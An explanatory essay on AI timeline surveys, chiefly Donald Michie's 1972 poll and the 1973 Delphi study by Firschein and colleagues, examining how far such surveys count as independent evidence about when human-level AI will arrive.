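# Early expert surveys on when AI would arrive, and whether they are independent evidence

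## What it means for two surveys to be independent

Since 1972, researchers have repeatedly asked experts when machines will match the intellectual abilities of an adult human. This threshold is usually called human-level AI, and polls about its date are called AI timeline surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, lists them in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). The list was last updated in January 2024 and has twenty entries, from a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists by the British AI researcher Donald Michie to a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Where the organisers asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, the median answers fall between 2035 and 2074.

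How much agreement among the surveys on AI Impacts' list strengthens a conclusion depends on how independent they are. Twenty surveys might amount to nearly twenty pieces of evidence or to only a few, depending on what they have in common. The same applies to comparisons between whole methods. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal", though they add that all the methods have significant limitations. Their argument, too, depends on the methods being independent.

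### What a timeline survey asks

Some organisers ask only for a date. A person who answers "2050" may mean the year by which they think AI has an even chance of arriving, the single most likely year, or a year by which they feel fairly sure it will have arrived. AI Impacts is unsure whether the answers to three surveys from 2005 to 2007 are equivalent to even-chance dates.

Most later survey organisers ask for probabilities. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Each respondent named the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent chance of existing. Someone who answers 2030, 2045 and 2100 gives both a best guess and an indication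 of how unsure they are.

The organisers then summarise the answers in one figure, usually the median, which is the year with half the answers before it and half after. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median for the 50 percent date was 2040, while the ordinary average was 2081. The form accepted years from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers make the average much later but barely change the median. Respondents could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both figures. This hardly matters for the 50 percent date, since only seven people chose "never". For the 90 percent date 28 people did, about one in six, so the published median of 2075 is, if anything, too early for the group as a whole.

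Some headline years are not medians in this sense. For the 2023 survey on AI Impacts' list, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported 2047, the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent.

A survey's sampling frame is the list or group from which its organisers draw respondents. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it was everyone who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015. A different frame can give a very different answer. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for participants in an online forecasting survey, seventeen years earlier than the figure from Grace and colleagues. Not all of that gap comes from the frame, because the forecasters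 also answered later and considered only cognitive tasks.

The response rate is the share of the people contacted who answer. For the NIPS and ICML authors it was 21 percent, or 352 out of 1,634. Across Müller and Bostrom's four groups it ranged from 10 percent, among members of the Greek AI association, to 65 percent, among people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. A low rate biases the results only if the people who don't answer hold different views from those who do, and some people don't answer for that reason. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to establish whether the people who didn't answer held different views.

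A survey's instrument is its questionnaire, including the questions, definitions and answer options. The same abbreviation can mean different things in two instruments. Müller and Bostrom use HLMI for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, whereas Grace and colleagues use it for machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second standard is much higher, but a reader who sees only "HLMI: 2040" and "HLMI: 2047" in a list will miss the difference.

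### Independence, given the truth

Two surveys are independent evidence if a reader who already knew the truth could not predict the results of one any better by learning the results of the other. In everyday speech, surveys are independent if different people ran them, but that is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to be independent evidence.

The words "given the truth" matter because competent opinions are correlated. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) illustrates this with two jurors. If both are competent, learning that one thinks the defendant guilty makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and therefore more likely that the other juror thinks so too. Requiring no correlation at all would exclude the sources worth consulting. Independence given the truth requires only that no correlation remain once we know whether the defendant is guilty.

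Put formally, let T be the year in which human-level AI in fact arrives, and let R1 and R2 be the medians from two surveys. The surveys are independent evidence about T if, for every possible value of T,

P(R2 | R1, T) = P(R2 | T)

The left side is the probability of the second result for someone who knows both the true year and the first result. The right side is its probability for someone who knows only the true year. If the two are equal, the first result adds no information about the second once the true year is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the same condition for two witnesses, using the standard phrase that the fact "screens off" each report from the other. A survey's error is its median minus T, so independence means that knowing the size and direction of one survey's error doesn't help predict the other's.

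Two reports may not be independent if something other than the truth influences both. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the weather as an example. If sunshine makes jurors more forgiving, two votes to acquit may partly reflect the same sunny day, even if the jurors never speak to each other.

Timeline surveys probably cannot be strictly independent. Unlike two witnesses who saw a crime from different windows, the respondents had not seen the arrival of human-level AI, and a future date cannot cause anyone's answer in the present. They could only reason from the state of the field and its history, which were mostly the same for all of them. The practical question is how far a given pair of surveys falls short of independence, and why.

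### Four ways for surveys to depend on each other

Two surveys are least independent when they report the same data. Suppose a magazine prints a poll in March, a professor presents the figures in a June lecture without naming the magazine, and a librarian files the two reports as separate polls. The second report adds no information, however different it looks from the first. One dataset of AI predictions seems to include Michie's 1972 poll twice in this way.

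Surveys can also share respondents. Suppose two universities poll the guests of one robotics conference, in spring and again in autumn, and 40 of the 100 people in the autumn poll had also answered in spring. Someone who was too optimistic in spring will probably still be too optimistic in autumn, so part of the error comes along with the person. Müller and Bostrom had a mild version of the problem inside their own study. Several people belonged to more than one of their four groups, and the organisers sent each of them a single questionnaire but counted the reply once for every group. (For the combined total the question does not arise in the same way, but anyone who compares the groups is comparing some people with themselves.)

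Other organisers deliberately survey the same people again, in what is called a panel design. If the forecast moves, the reason cannot be that different people answered. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), fielded in late 2019, included a small panel of researchers who had answered the 2016 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 people who completed both the first and the eighth wave of a running panel. These designs are good for measuring changes of mind, but they make poor second opinions because the same people are answering again.

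Two surveys with no respondents in common can still share biases if they use the same questionnaire. For example, if pollsters in Japan and Brazil both used a form on which the latest available year was 2060, neither could record a later answer. Grace and colleagues measured how large such biases can be. They gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. Logically, both versions should produce the same forecast, but the respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Earlier surveys in the series had shown the same tendency, and nobody knows which version is more accurate.

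Organisers have good reason to keep a survey's questions unchanged, because new wording would spoil comparisons over time. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the series, its questions have stayed almost identical from one survey to the next. Grace and colleagues even kept a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency, so the fixed-years version of the HLMI question has a 40-year horizon where the other questions have 50. Müller and Bostrom likewise modelled their questions on older polls so that readers could compare the answers. Their one questionnaire accounts for four of the twenty entries on AI Impacts' list.

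The remaining way for surveys to be dependent is through shared information, which is the hardest to see from a table of results. Suppose a Finnish team and a Canadian team write their own questions and poll different people, but all of those people have just watched the same film of a household robot, which later turns out to be a fake. Papers, demonstrations and famous forecasts can mislead both groups in the same way. In the classical theory of juries, which assumes independence, a large enough jury of competent people is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that when jurors share one body of evidence, adding more of them only brings the chance of a correct verdict closer to the chance that the evidence is not misleading. They argue that many expert panels are in the same position.

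Something like this may have happened between 2022 and 2023. The even-odds date for HLMI in Grace and colleagues' surveys had moved only from 2061 to 2060 over the previous six years. It then moved to 2047 in one year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters on the dangers of AI. The surveys cannot show which of these events changed people's minds, but the same news reached other forecasters, including prediction-market traders and people who model computing power. Respondents can also read earlier surveys, and the invitations to Grace's surveys have linked to previous ones.

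The three methods in Sarma and colleagues' argument differ in participants and instruments, so their common shift is unlikely to be an accident of wording or of one unusual sample. That makes the shift somewhat stronger evidence, but the methods differ much less in the information their participants had. We would see the same shift whether the events of 2023 were a good guide to the future or a poor one that moved everyone in the wrong direction.

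### Agreement and disagreement

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic account of why agreement is persuasive. In his example, several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each could have told any of a vast number of false stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had all told the same false one. The likeliest explanation is that the story is true. If the witnesses were not independent, their agreement on a false story would not be remarkable, since they may have rehearsed it.

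Lewis also held that each witness needs some credibility of their own. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing that independence was enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Erik Olsson proved Lewis right on the standard definitions. If two reports are independent given the truth, and neither makes the claim more likely on its own, then the two together do not make it more likely either. (Michael Huemer has since defended BonJour's side with different definitions.) For timeline surveys, Olsson's result means that agreement between independent respondents strengthens the evidence only if they have some insight into the question.

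An example with invented numbers shows how independent results multiply the odds. Suppose the question is whether human-level AI will arrive before 2050, and the odds start out even. Suppose also that a survey is three times as likely to report a median before 2050 if the answer is yes than if it is no. One such result moves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A second, independent result of the same quality moves them to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the second result is a reprint of the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1, because it would have agreed with the first whatever the truth. Most real pairs of surveys fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated.

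Agreement between surveys can come from dependence, and disagreement doesn't show that they are independent. Two clocks set by the same radio signal will show different times if one owner sets his ten minutes fast, but both will go wrong if the signal fails. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the organisers randomly assigned some respondents to estimate when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others to estimate when every occupation would be fully automatable. All were drawn from one sampling frame and surveyed in the same month. The answers gave even odds by 2047 for the first question and by 2116 for the second. The 69-year gap does not make those two figures independent evidence.

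The same can happen between surveys. In a poll at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, the branch of AI research that aims directly at human-level machines, the median date for even odds of a machine passing the Turing test was 2040. Two years later, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at another conference, and the median date for even odds of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Müller and Bostrom note that the two groups overlapped significantly but that the later one was a bit more guarded. The ten-year difference could come from the change of wording, from people who attended only one of the conferences, or from people who changed their minds in between. Whatever the reason, any misjudgement that returning participants still held in 2011 could have pulled both medians the same way.

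## Donald Michie's 1972 poll of sixty-seven computer scientists

Donald Michie first published the oldest survey on AI Impacts' list in the journal *Nature* on 23 February 1973. It took up a few sentences and a graph near the end of a six-page article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, which is mostly about game-playing programs, robots and ways of representing knowledge in a computer. Michie had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and then a geneticist before he took up computing. By 1972 he directed the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. "Machine intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" meant much the same thing at the time.

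Michie was fairly hopeful himself. He listed seven abilities that a basic thinking machine would need, such as making a plan and recovering when the plan fails, and he thought that each already existed in some experimental system. He thought complete working models "at the most primitive level" were "not very far off". He wanted an objective basis for forecasting how long it would take to bring such a model up to near-human performance, but he found none and resorted to a poll.

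### The questions and the answers

The poll covered sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Michie's graph shows how many years they expected to pass before each of four developments: a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level", "significant industrial spin-off", contributions from machine intelligence to the study of the brain, and contributions from the study of the brain to machine intelligence.

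Michie summarised the answers to two more questions in words, without giving counts. Most respondents thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. About half of those who replied to the other question rated the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs as "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

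For the question about adult human-level intelligence, Luke Muehlhauser, who was studying old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, worked out percentages. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, took them from a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which appears to contain the same data as Michie's graph. By Muehlhauser's count, 27% of respondents expected such a system within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

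AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* states that almost all participants predicted human-level systems would take more than twenty years, but by these percentages more than a quarter chose twenty years or less. The same page also describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, which fits the percentages much better.

### What "fifty years" means

The median answer was fifty years from 1972, or 2022. When the sixty-seven answers are ordered from earliest to latest, the median is the 34th. About 18 people chose twenty years or less, and those who chose fifty years bring the total to about 39, or 59%, so the 34th answer is fifty years.

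That figure is much less precise than it looks, because the form offered so few choices. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted what appear to be only five options, and pointed out that people who really expected human-level AI in thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. If everyone between 20 and 50 did the same, the median of their actual expectations could have been anywhere from 1992 to 2022. For a rough guess, suppose that the people in this group were spread evenly across the thirty years. The median falls 23 percentage points into a group of 32, so it would be

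20 + 30 × 23/32 ≈ 42 years

or about 2014. Nobody knows whether they were spread evenly, but the exercise shows how much of the "2022" may come from the form.

About 28 people chose "more than fifty years". If six of the others had done the same, that would have been the median answer, and anyone compiling a list of surveys would have had no date to enter. An average can't be calculated either, because the last option has no upper limit.

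As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the form also didn't ask people how confident they were, so a tick at "50" is as ambiguous as any other date given without a probability. Some people's views hardly fitted the scale. By 1977 John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where the field got its name, was saying that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range that covers every option on Michie's form. The 2022 date therefore differs in kind from the even-chance dates that Müller and Bostrom collected four decades later, although the two are often listed together.

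No machine of the kind Michie described existed by the end of 2022. On Muehlhauser's percentages, roughly six in ten respondents were too early, and the four in ten who answered "more than fifty years" were right. But that answer was easy to get right, because it would have been correct whether the machine arrived in 2023 or in 2500.

### Where the questionnaire came from

In *Nature*, Michie mentions "an opinion poll taken last year" without saying who took it, so AI Impacts reasonably notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll. Archival work has since answered the question.

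Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, traced the questionnaire to a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence research. Michie organised the meeting at Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation conference centre on Lake Como in Italy, from 11 to 15 June 1972. The official participants were ten men, including Michie, McCarthy, researchers from Stanford, IBM and Xerox, and one outsider, Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie described as a "lay assessor".

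Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" and significant industrial spin-off would arrive. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, be enhanced or stay unaffected, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". A copy survives in the Rockefeller Archive Center in New York. According to Powell, Michie later distributed the same survey to the sixty-seven computer scientists and published those results in *Nature*. In the article, Michie describes the Serbelloni meeting just after the poll but doesn't mention that the participants had filled in the same form.

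Two copies presumably let Michie see whether five days of discussion had changed anyone's mind, which makes the Serbelloni exercise a very small panel study. Powell gives no results from either day, though they might show how far a few days of discussion can change experts' views.

The wording also changed slightly, from intelligence "approximating" that of adult humans on the form to intelligence "at adult human level" in the *Nature* caption. A machine could approximate an adult's intelligence some years before it reached an adult's level, so someone who reads only the caption may think the forecasts were about a somewhat harder target. The caption's wording would probably have changed few answers, since the options were as far apart as twenty and fifty years.

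### Lighthill and Michie's interest in forecasts

While Michie was preparing the meeting, his research was under threat. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, had been reviewing British AI research for the Science Research Council, which funded it. He submitted his report in 1972, and it came out the following year. Lighthill wanted funding to move from building robots to biomedical and industrial applications, and he was especially critical of Michie's work. In February 1972 Michie wrote that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it".

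Powell argues that this pressure influenced the Serbelloni meeting. In April 1971 Michie had planned to discuss only threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's self-image. By the time the group met, its terms of reference also covered benefits, and its report contained roughly as many benefits as risks. Powell says only that the Lighthill review might have caused the change, and notes that scientists in Britain and the United States were turning towards industry anyway. The poll's question about industrial spin-off fits the same pattern, because Michie's critics wanted practical results from his laboratory and he had an obvious use for expert opinion on when those results would come.

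The funding dispute does not fully explain the poll, though. Michie had been corresponding with the Rockefeller Foundation about the meeting since August 1970, well before he complained about Lighthill, and his interest continued after the report appeared. He asked for four thousand pounds for a two-year study of social implications, tried and failed to arrange further meetings in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and planned an Edinburgh course that would cover how to predict rates of development in machine intelligence.

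The human-level results did little to promote the field either, yet Michie published them. About three-quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years. A sceptic could reply that a distant date suited him, because it made a takeover seem remote while leaving time for useful products. Either way, his motives matter mainly because they could have affected whom he chose to ask, and there is very little evidence about that.

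### Who were the sixty-seven?

Michie did not publish the respondents' names, explain how he had chosen them or give a response rate. We know only that they were British and American computer scientists in or near the field. "Near" could include an engineer who built computers and thought little of AI, or a philosopher of logic who had learned to program.

Powell found that Michie talked of wanting varied viewpoints at Villa Serbelloni but mostly invited friends and fellow researchers. William Olson, who ran the villa, complained afterwards that the group had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". If Michie picked the sixty-seven poll respondents in the same way, many of them would have known one another, read the same papers and perhaps picked up the same guesses about the future from each other. Some of the Serbelloni participants would also have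 met his description of the respondents. Nobody has established whether he included any of them in the poll. If he did, they might have answered the same questions three times in one year.

The number of respondents is uncertain. Michie gives it as sixty-seven, as does an AI Impacts page published on 9 January 2015. Three days later, Grace gave it as sixty-three without explaining the difference.

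The percentages in the 1973 table (27, 32 and 42) don't show whether the total was 67 people or 63. The closest split of 67 people is 18, 21 and 28, which gives 27, 31 and 42 percent. The closest split of 63 is 17, 20 and 26, which gives 27, 32 and 41 percent. Each split misses the table by one percentage point in one group, so a small rounding error could explain either mismatch.

There are at least two innocent explanations. Four people may have returned the form but skipped the question about human-level intelligence. Michie's phrase "of those replying", used about the takeover question, suggests that some people did leave blanks. Or sixty-seven people may have received the form and sixty-three returned it. Powell writes that Michie distributed the survey to sixty-seven people, whereas Michie writes that the poll was taken among sixty-seven. If the second explanation is correct, the response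 rate was 94%, far higher than in any of the later surveys described so far, and more typical of people doing a favour for a colleague than of strangers answering a questionnaire. Both explanations are guesses, but four people are too few to change the median in either case.

### Were early researchers all optimists?

Grace used Michie's poll to argue against early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. The median respondent expected to wait fifty years, while most later surveys up to 2015 had medians of thirty to forty years. When Grace wrote, forty-three years after the poll, almost three-quarters of the respondents had yet to be proved wrong. People in recent surveys still gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. Grace concluded that researchers may well have been very optimistic at the start, but had moved to something like present-day views by 1972.

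The reputation comes largely from a few famous people, whose forecasts Muehlhauser tracked down and read in context. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good, a close friend of Michie's from Bletchley Park, guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978.

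Muehlhauser thinks people often exaggerate the hype in these forecasts, and gives Simon's 1960 remark as an example. Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But a person can have a comparative advantage at a task that a machine does better, as long as the machine's lead is greater at other tasks. Simon could therefore have consistently believed that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have jobs.

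There is much stronger reason to doubt another well-known forecast. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years", and reported that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among his colleagues. Minsky denied having said it. Another researcher interviewed for the article complained of imaginary quotations, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Michie's poll is a further reason for doubt. If fifteen years had been a common estimate among AI researchers in 1970, more than 27% of his respondents would probably have chosen twenty years or less two years later.

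Grace considers whether Michie's respondents were unusual. A collection compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, contains only eleven other published predictions from before 1980. If sixty-three people disagree with eleven, Grace argues, the eleven are the outliers. Grace is asking what researchers believed, so it doesn't matter here whether the sixty-three had influenced one another. But the argument depends on whether they were typical of the field. A large group chosen in an unknown way could be less typical than a small one, particularly if many of its members worked only "close to" machine intelligence and had less faith in it.

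However, published forecasts are also a poor sample, and their bias supports Grace's argument. Most early AI papers don't predict a date. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it than Simon and Minsky did. A questionnaire reaches some of those people. There is also direct evidence of early doubters. In 1961 John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, told McCarthy at a panel discussion that he was "not at all converted" by McCarthy's case for greater optimism. Two years later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines outsmarting people and taking over was a very distant problem that might never arise.

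The comparison with later surveys is less certain. If the median was nearer forty-two years than fifty, Michie's respondents were about as optimistic as people surveyed in the 2000s and early 2010s. If most of those who ticked "50" meant thirty years or so, they were more optimistic. Grace acknowledges the rounding problem and claims only that Michie's respondents were not substantially more optimistic than modern ones. That seems likely, but the options on the form were too coarse to show it.

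The poll's date also limits the argument, because a poll from 1972 cannot show whether the field had always been divided or had been hopeful in 1960 and since become less so. By 1972 researchers had already had some serious disappointments. In 1966 an advisory committee found that useful machine translation of general scientific text was nowhere in sight, and the US government stopped funding it. Good's forecasts show how a person's expectations could shift over those years. In 1962 he expected the decisive machine in sixteen years, but by 1970 he was predicting it for about 1994, give or take ten years, which was twenty-four years away.

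The poll therefore counts against the idea that computer scientists were uniformly optimistic in 1972. About a quarter of the respondents expected human-level machines within twenty years, and many more expected to wait over fifty. The poll is weaker evidence about the late 1950s, when the field was new. No other survey from the period can confirm its results, because Muehlhauser knew of no later expert survey on the arrival of human-level AI until one in 2005, and the 1973 table that looks like a second poll seems to be Michie's own data.

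## The 1973 Delphi study by Firschein and colleagues

The paper with that table also reports its own survey. Firschein and colleagues, two of them at the aerospace company Lockheed and two at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), presented the paper in August 1973 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Stanford. They first mapped the field and thought up products that might come out of it. They then ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. They asked the experts when each product would exist, as a prototype and on the market, and how likely and how desirable its effects on society were.

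### How a Delphi study works

The RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, began developing the Delphi method in the late 1940s. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described the trial that made it widely known. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants, so slightly over half had ties to the organisation running the study. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people returned each one.

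Gordon and Helmer wanted to avoid the faults of committees, where people may follow a persuasive speaker or the majority, or be unwilling to give up a position they have taken in public. Their panellists answered separately on paper, and the organisers passed the group's views back to them without names.

The organisers first asked the panel on scientific breakthroughs to list inventions that it thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and condensed the replies into 49 possible developments. In the second round, each panellist divided the probability of each development among several periods, the latest of which began after 2013. Gordon and Helmer used these figures to work out the year by which each panellist gave the development a 50% chance. They then took the median of those years and the two quartiles, which cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

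For the third round, the organisers announced that the panel had reached a reasonable consensus on ten developments and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They chose 17 of the other 39 for further questions, reworded some, and asked panellists in the minority for their reasons. In the fourth round they sent out the majority's view and the minority's reasons, and asked for dates again.

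Gordon and Helmer followed two of the developments through all of this. The table gives the median for each, with the quartiles in brackets.

| Development | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide and accepted use of non-narcotic drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

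The gap between the quartiles shrank from 51 years to 20 for the first development and from 66 years to 20 for the second. The median for personality drugs also moved 67 years earlier, which is odd, because the minority's reasons in the last round all favoured a later date: research had barely begun, and public hostility would cause delays. The majority's view may have influenced people more than the arguments did, or the shift may have had another cause, since the organisers had reworded the question between rounds and some panellists had dropped out or joined. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that clearer wording had helped to narrow the ranges, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians.

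Their charts list each panel's items in order of median date, which puts limits on the dates for some AI-like items. The breakthroughs panel placed automated language translators fourth out of 31, ahead of reliable weather forecasts, whose median was 1975, so the median for machine translation was 1975 or earlier. The American advisory committee gave its discouraging verdict on machine translation two years after the survey. A direct link between a brain and a computer to extend a person's intelligence came after the gene item, so its median was 2000 or later. On the automation panel's list, a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 came after the widespread use of robots for housework and refuse collection. That order turned out to be wrong, since by the 2020s language models were good at answering printed test questions, but few homes had a robot that could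 do more than clean a floor.

### Why feedback makes the answers dependent

Suppose five panellists expect an invention in 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2030. The organisers report the median, 1990, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The new answers run from 1985 to 2010, so the spread has fallen from 50 years to 25, but the median is still 1990. If the invention arrives in 2020, the median is still 30 years too early, although the panel looks twice as sure as before.

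Delphi studies are designed to bring panellists' answers closer together. All five panellists moved towards the same number, so their revised answers are also no longer independent given the truth.

Real panellists also see reasons, and can learn from them. On the gene question, a minority argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which would first require a way to grow embryos outside the womb. The argument was mistaken, but a panellist who had never considered the problem might sensibly have chosen a later date because of it. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported that they had treated infants with an inherited immune deficiency by putting a working gene into their bone marrow cells. The panel's median had stayed at 2000, so the feedback did no visible harm in this case.

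The procedure also made it easier to agree than to disagree, because only panellists whose estimates were far from the majority's had to write a justification. Busy panellists could avoid this by moving their estimates a few years closer.

Even RAND's six panels were not fully independent of one another. Gordon and Helmer sent every participant the questionnaires for all six, and some people answered more than one. Machine translation and the link between brain and computer were on the lists of both the breakthroughs panel and the automation panel. Agreement between the two panels on these items would be weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never seen each other's questions.

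The war panel shows how hard it is to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of news. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, its members estimated the chance of another major war. Among those who answered both times, nobody raised their estimate of the chance of war within ten years, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original figure. Gordon and Helmer thought events in those seven months had made people more hopeful. But the panellists had also spent the time appraising 42 proposals that members had made for preventing war, which might have had the same effect.

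When surveys are combined, the final median of a Delphi panel is therefore best treated as one group judgement, however many people contributed to it. The gap between the final quartiles doesn't measure the group's likely error. The answers given before the first feedback are a better guide to how much the experts disagreed.

### Sackman's criticism and the case for Delphi

RAND itself published a severe attack on the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 studies and concluded that the agreement they reported was "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Sackman also objected that the questions were often vague, that panellists gave snap judgements on complicated matters, and that organisers had no repeatable way to decide who was an expert. Experts and lay people often gave indistinguishable answers. Sackman recommended that companies and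 government bodies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

Gordon and Helmer had anticipated some of these objections. They did not claim that their dates were reliable. They argued that planners have to rely on somebody's intuition about the distant future, and that most objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to intuitions that nobody has collected systematically. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore expert opinion altogether, but it is less effective against Sackman, who wanted to replace Delphi with carefully tested questionnaires and proper samples.

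Researchers at RAND had also run an extensive series of experiments on group opinion, which Dalkey (1969) reported in *The Delphi Method*. In RAND tests in 1967 and 1968, anonymous feedback had a slight advantage over face-to-face discussion. Many of the early questions were about facts found in an almanac, so Dalkey and Brown (1971) tried short-range predictions in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. Eight groups of about 20 senior students and graduates answered in two rounds, and Delphi was generally at least as effective as it had been with almanac questions.

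The experiments make it hard to dismiss feedback as pressure to conform, because conformity alone wouldn't be expected to improve answers. But they used questions whose answers the experimenters could soon check, and nobody in 1974 could check a forecast about 1990. Sackman's own case was also incomplete, since the report describes the unreliability of most Delphi results as "suggested, but not proven".

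Neither side needed to settle whether the panellists' answers were independent. Feedback might bring a panel's median closer to the truth while making the answers less independent. Someone who wants a single best estimate may reasonably accept this, but the final round can't show how many experts reached the same view on their own.

### A project of three Bay Area societies

L. Stephen Coles of SRI, who wrote the 1973 paper with three colleagues, also edited the newsletter of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on artificial intelligence. In the October 1972 SIGART Newsletter, Coles announced a major project for the coming year to estimate the probabilities of specific technical achievements in AI and their consequences for society. The San Francisco Bay Area chapters of SIGART, the World Future Society, and the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society of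 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had agreed to draw up a Delphi questionnaire together. Coles invited readers to help design it and suggested distributing it nationally through the newsletter or the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet.

The announcement came four months before Michie's poll results appeared in *Nature*, and it describes an exercise with its own organisers, questions and method. The Delphi was therefore a separate survey, even though the paper that reports it also prints the table that AI Impacts traces to Michie's poll.

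The two surveys were still not fully separate. Some people may have taken part in both, but without lists of names nobody can check. The organisers also followed each other's work. The October 1972 issue with Coles's announcement quotes Michie's August article in *New Scientist*, including I. J. Good's belief that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would come within five years of a chess program that could beat the world champion. When Coles and his co-authors presented their results at Stanford, Michie also attended and introduced recordings of a televised debate with Lighthill, as Coles recounted in the SIGART Newsletter (1973).

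### The products and their dates

Firschein and colleagues described their results to a wider audience of engineers in the magazine IEEE Spectrum (1974). They had taken a list of 21 hypothetical products to a workshop of the San Francisco chapter of the IEEE society. Participants imagined advising the board of "International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc." on its first product line. They agreed that 13 products were feasible and likely to be available within fifteen years.

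In parallel, 41 AI experts took part in a three-round Delphi study. The magazine article describes nine products in detail and gives an expected date for a prototype of each.

| Product | Expected prototype |
|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face, fully automatic | Late 1970s |
| Industrial robot with eye-hand coordination | About 1980 |
| Medical diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | About 1980 |
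| Order taker that answers spoken questions from a large catalogue | About 1980 |
| Game player that can learn a new game as a person would | By 1980 |
| Tutor that teaches nearly as well as a human teacher | Early 1980s |
| System that monitors incoming information and draws conclusions | Early 1980s |
| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed, with no more errors than a typist | Mid-1980s |
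| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s |

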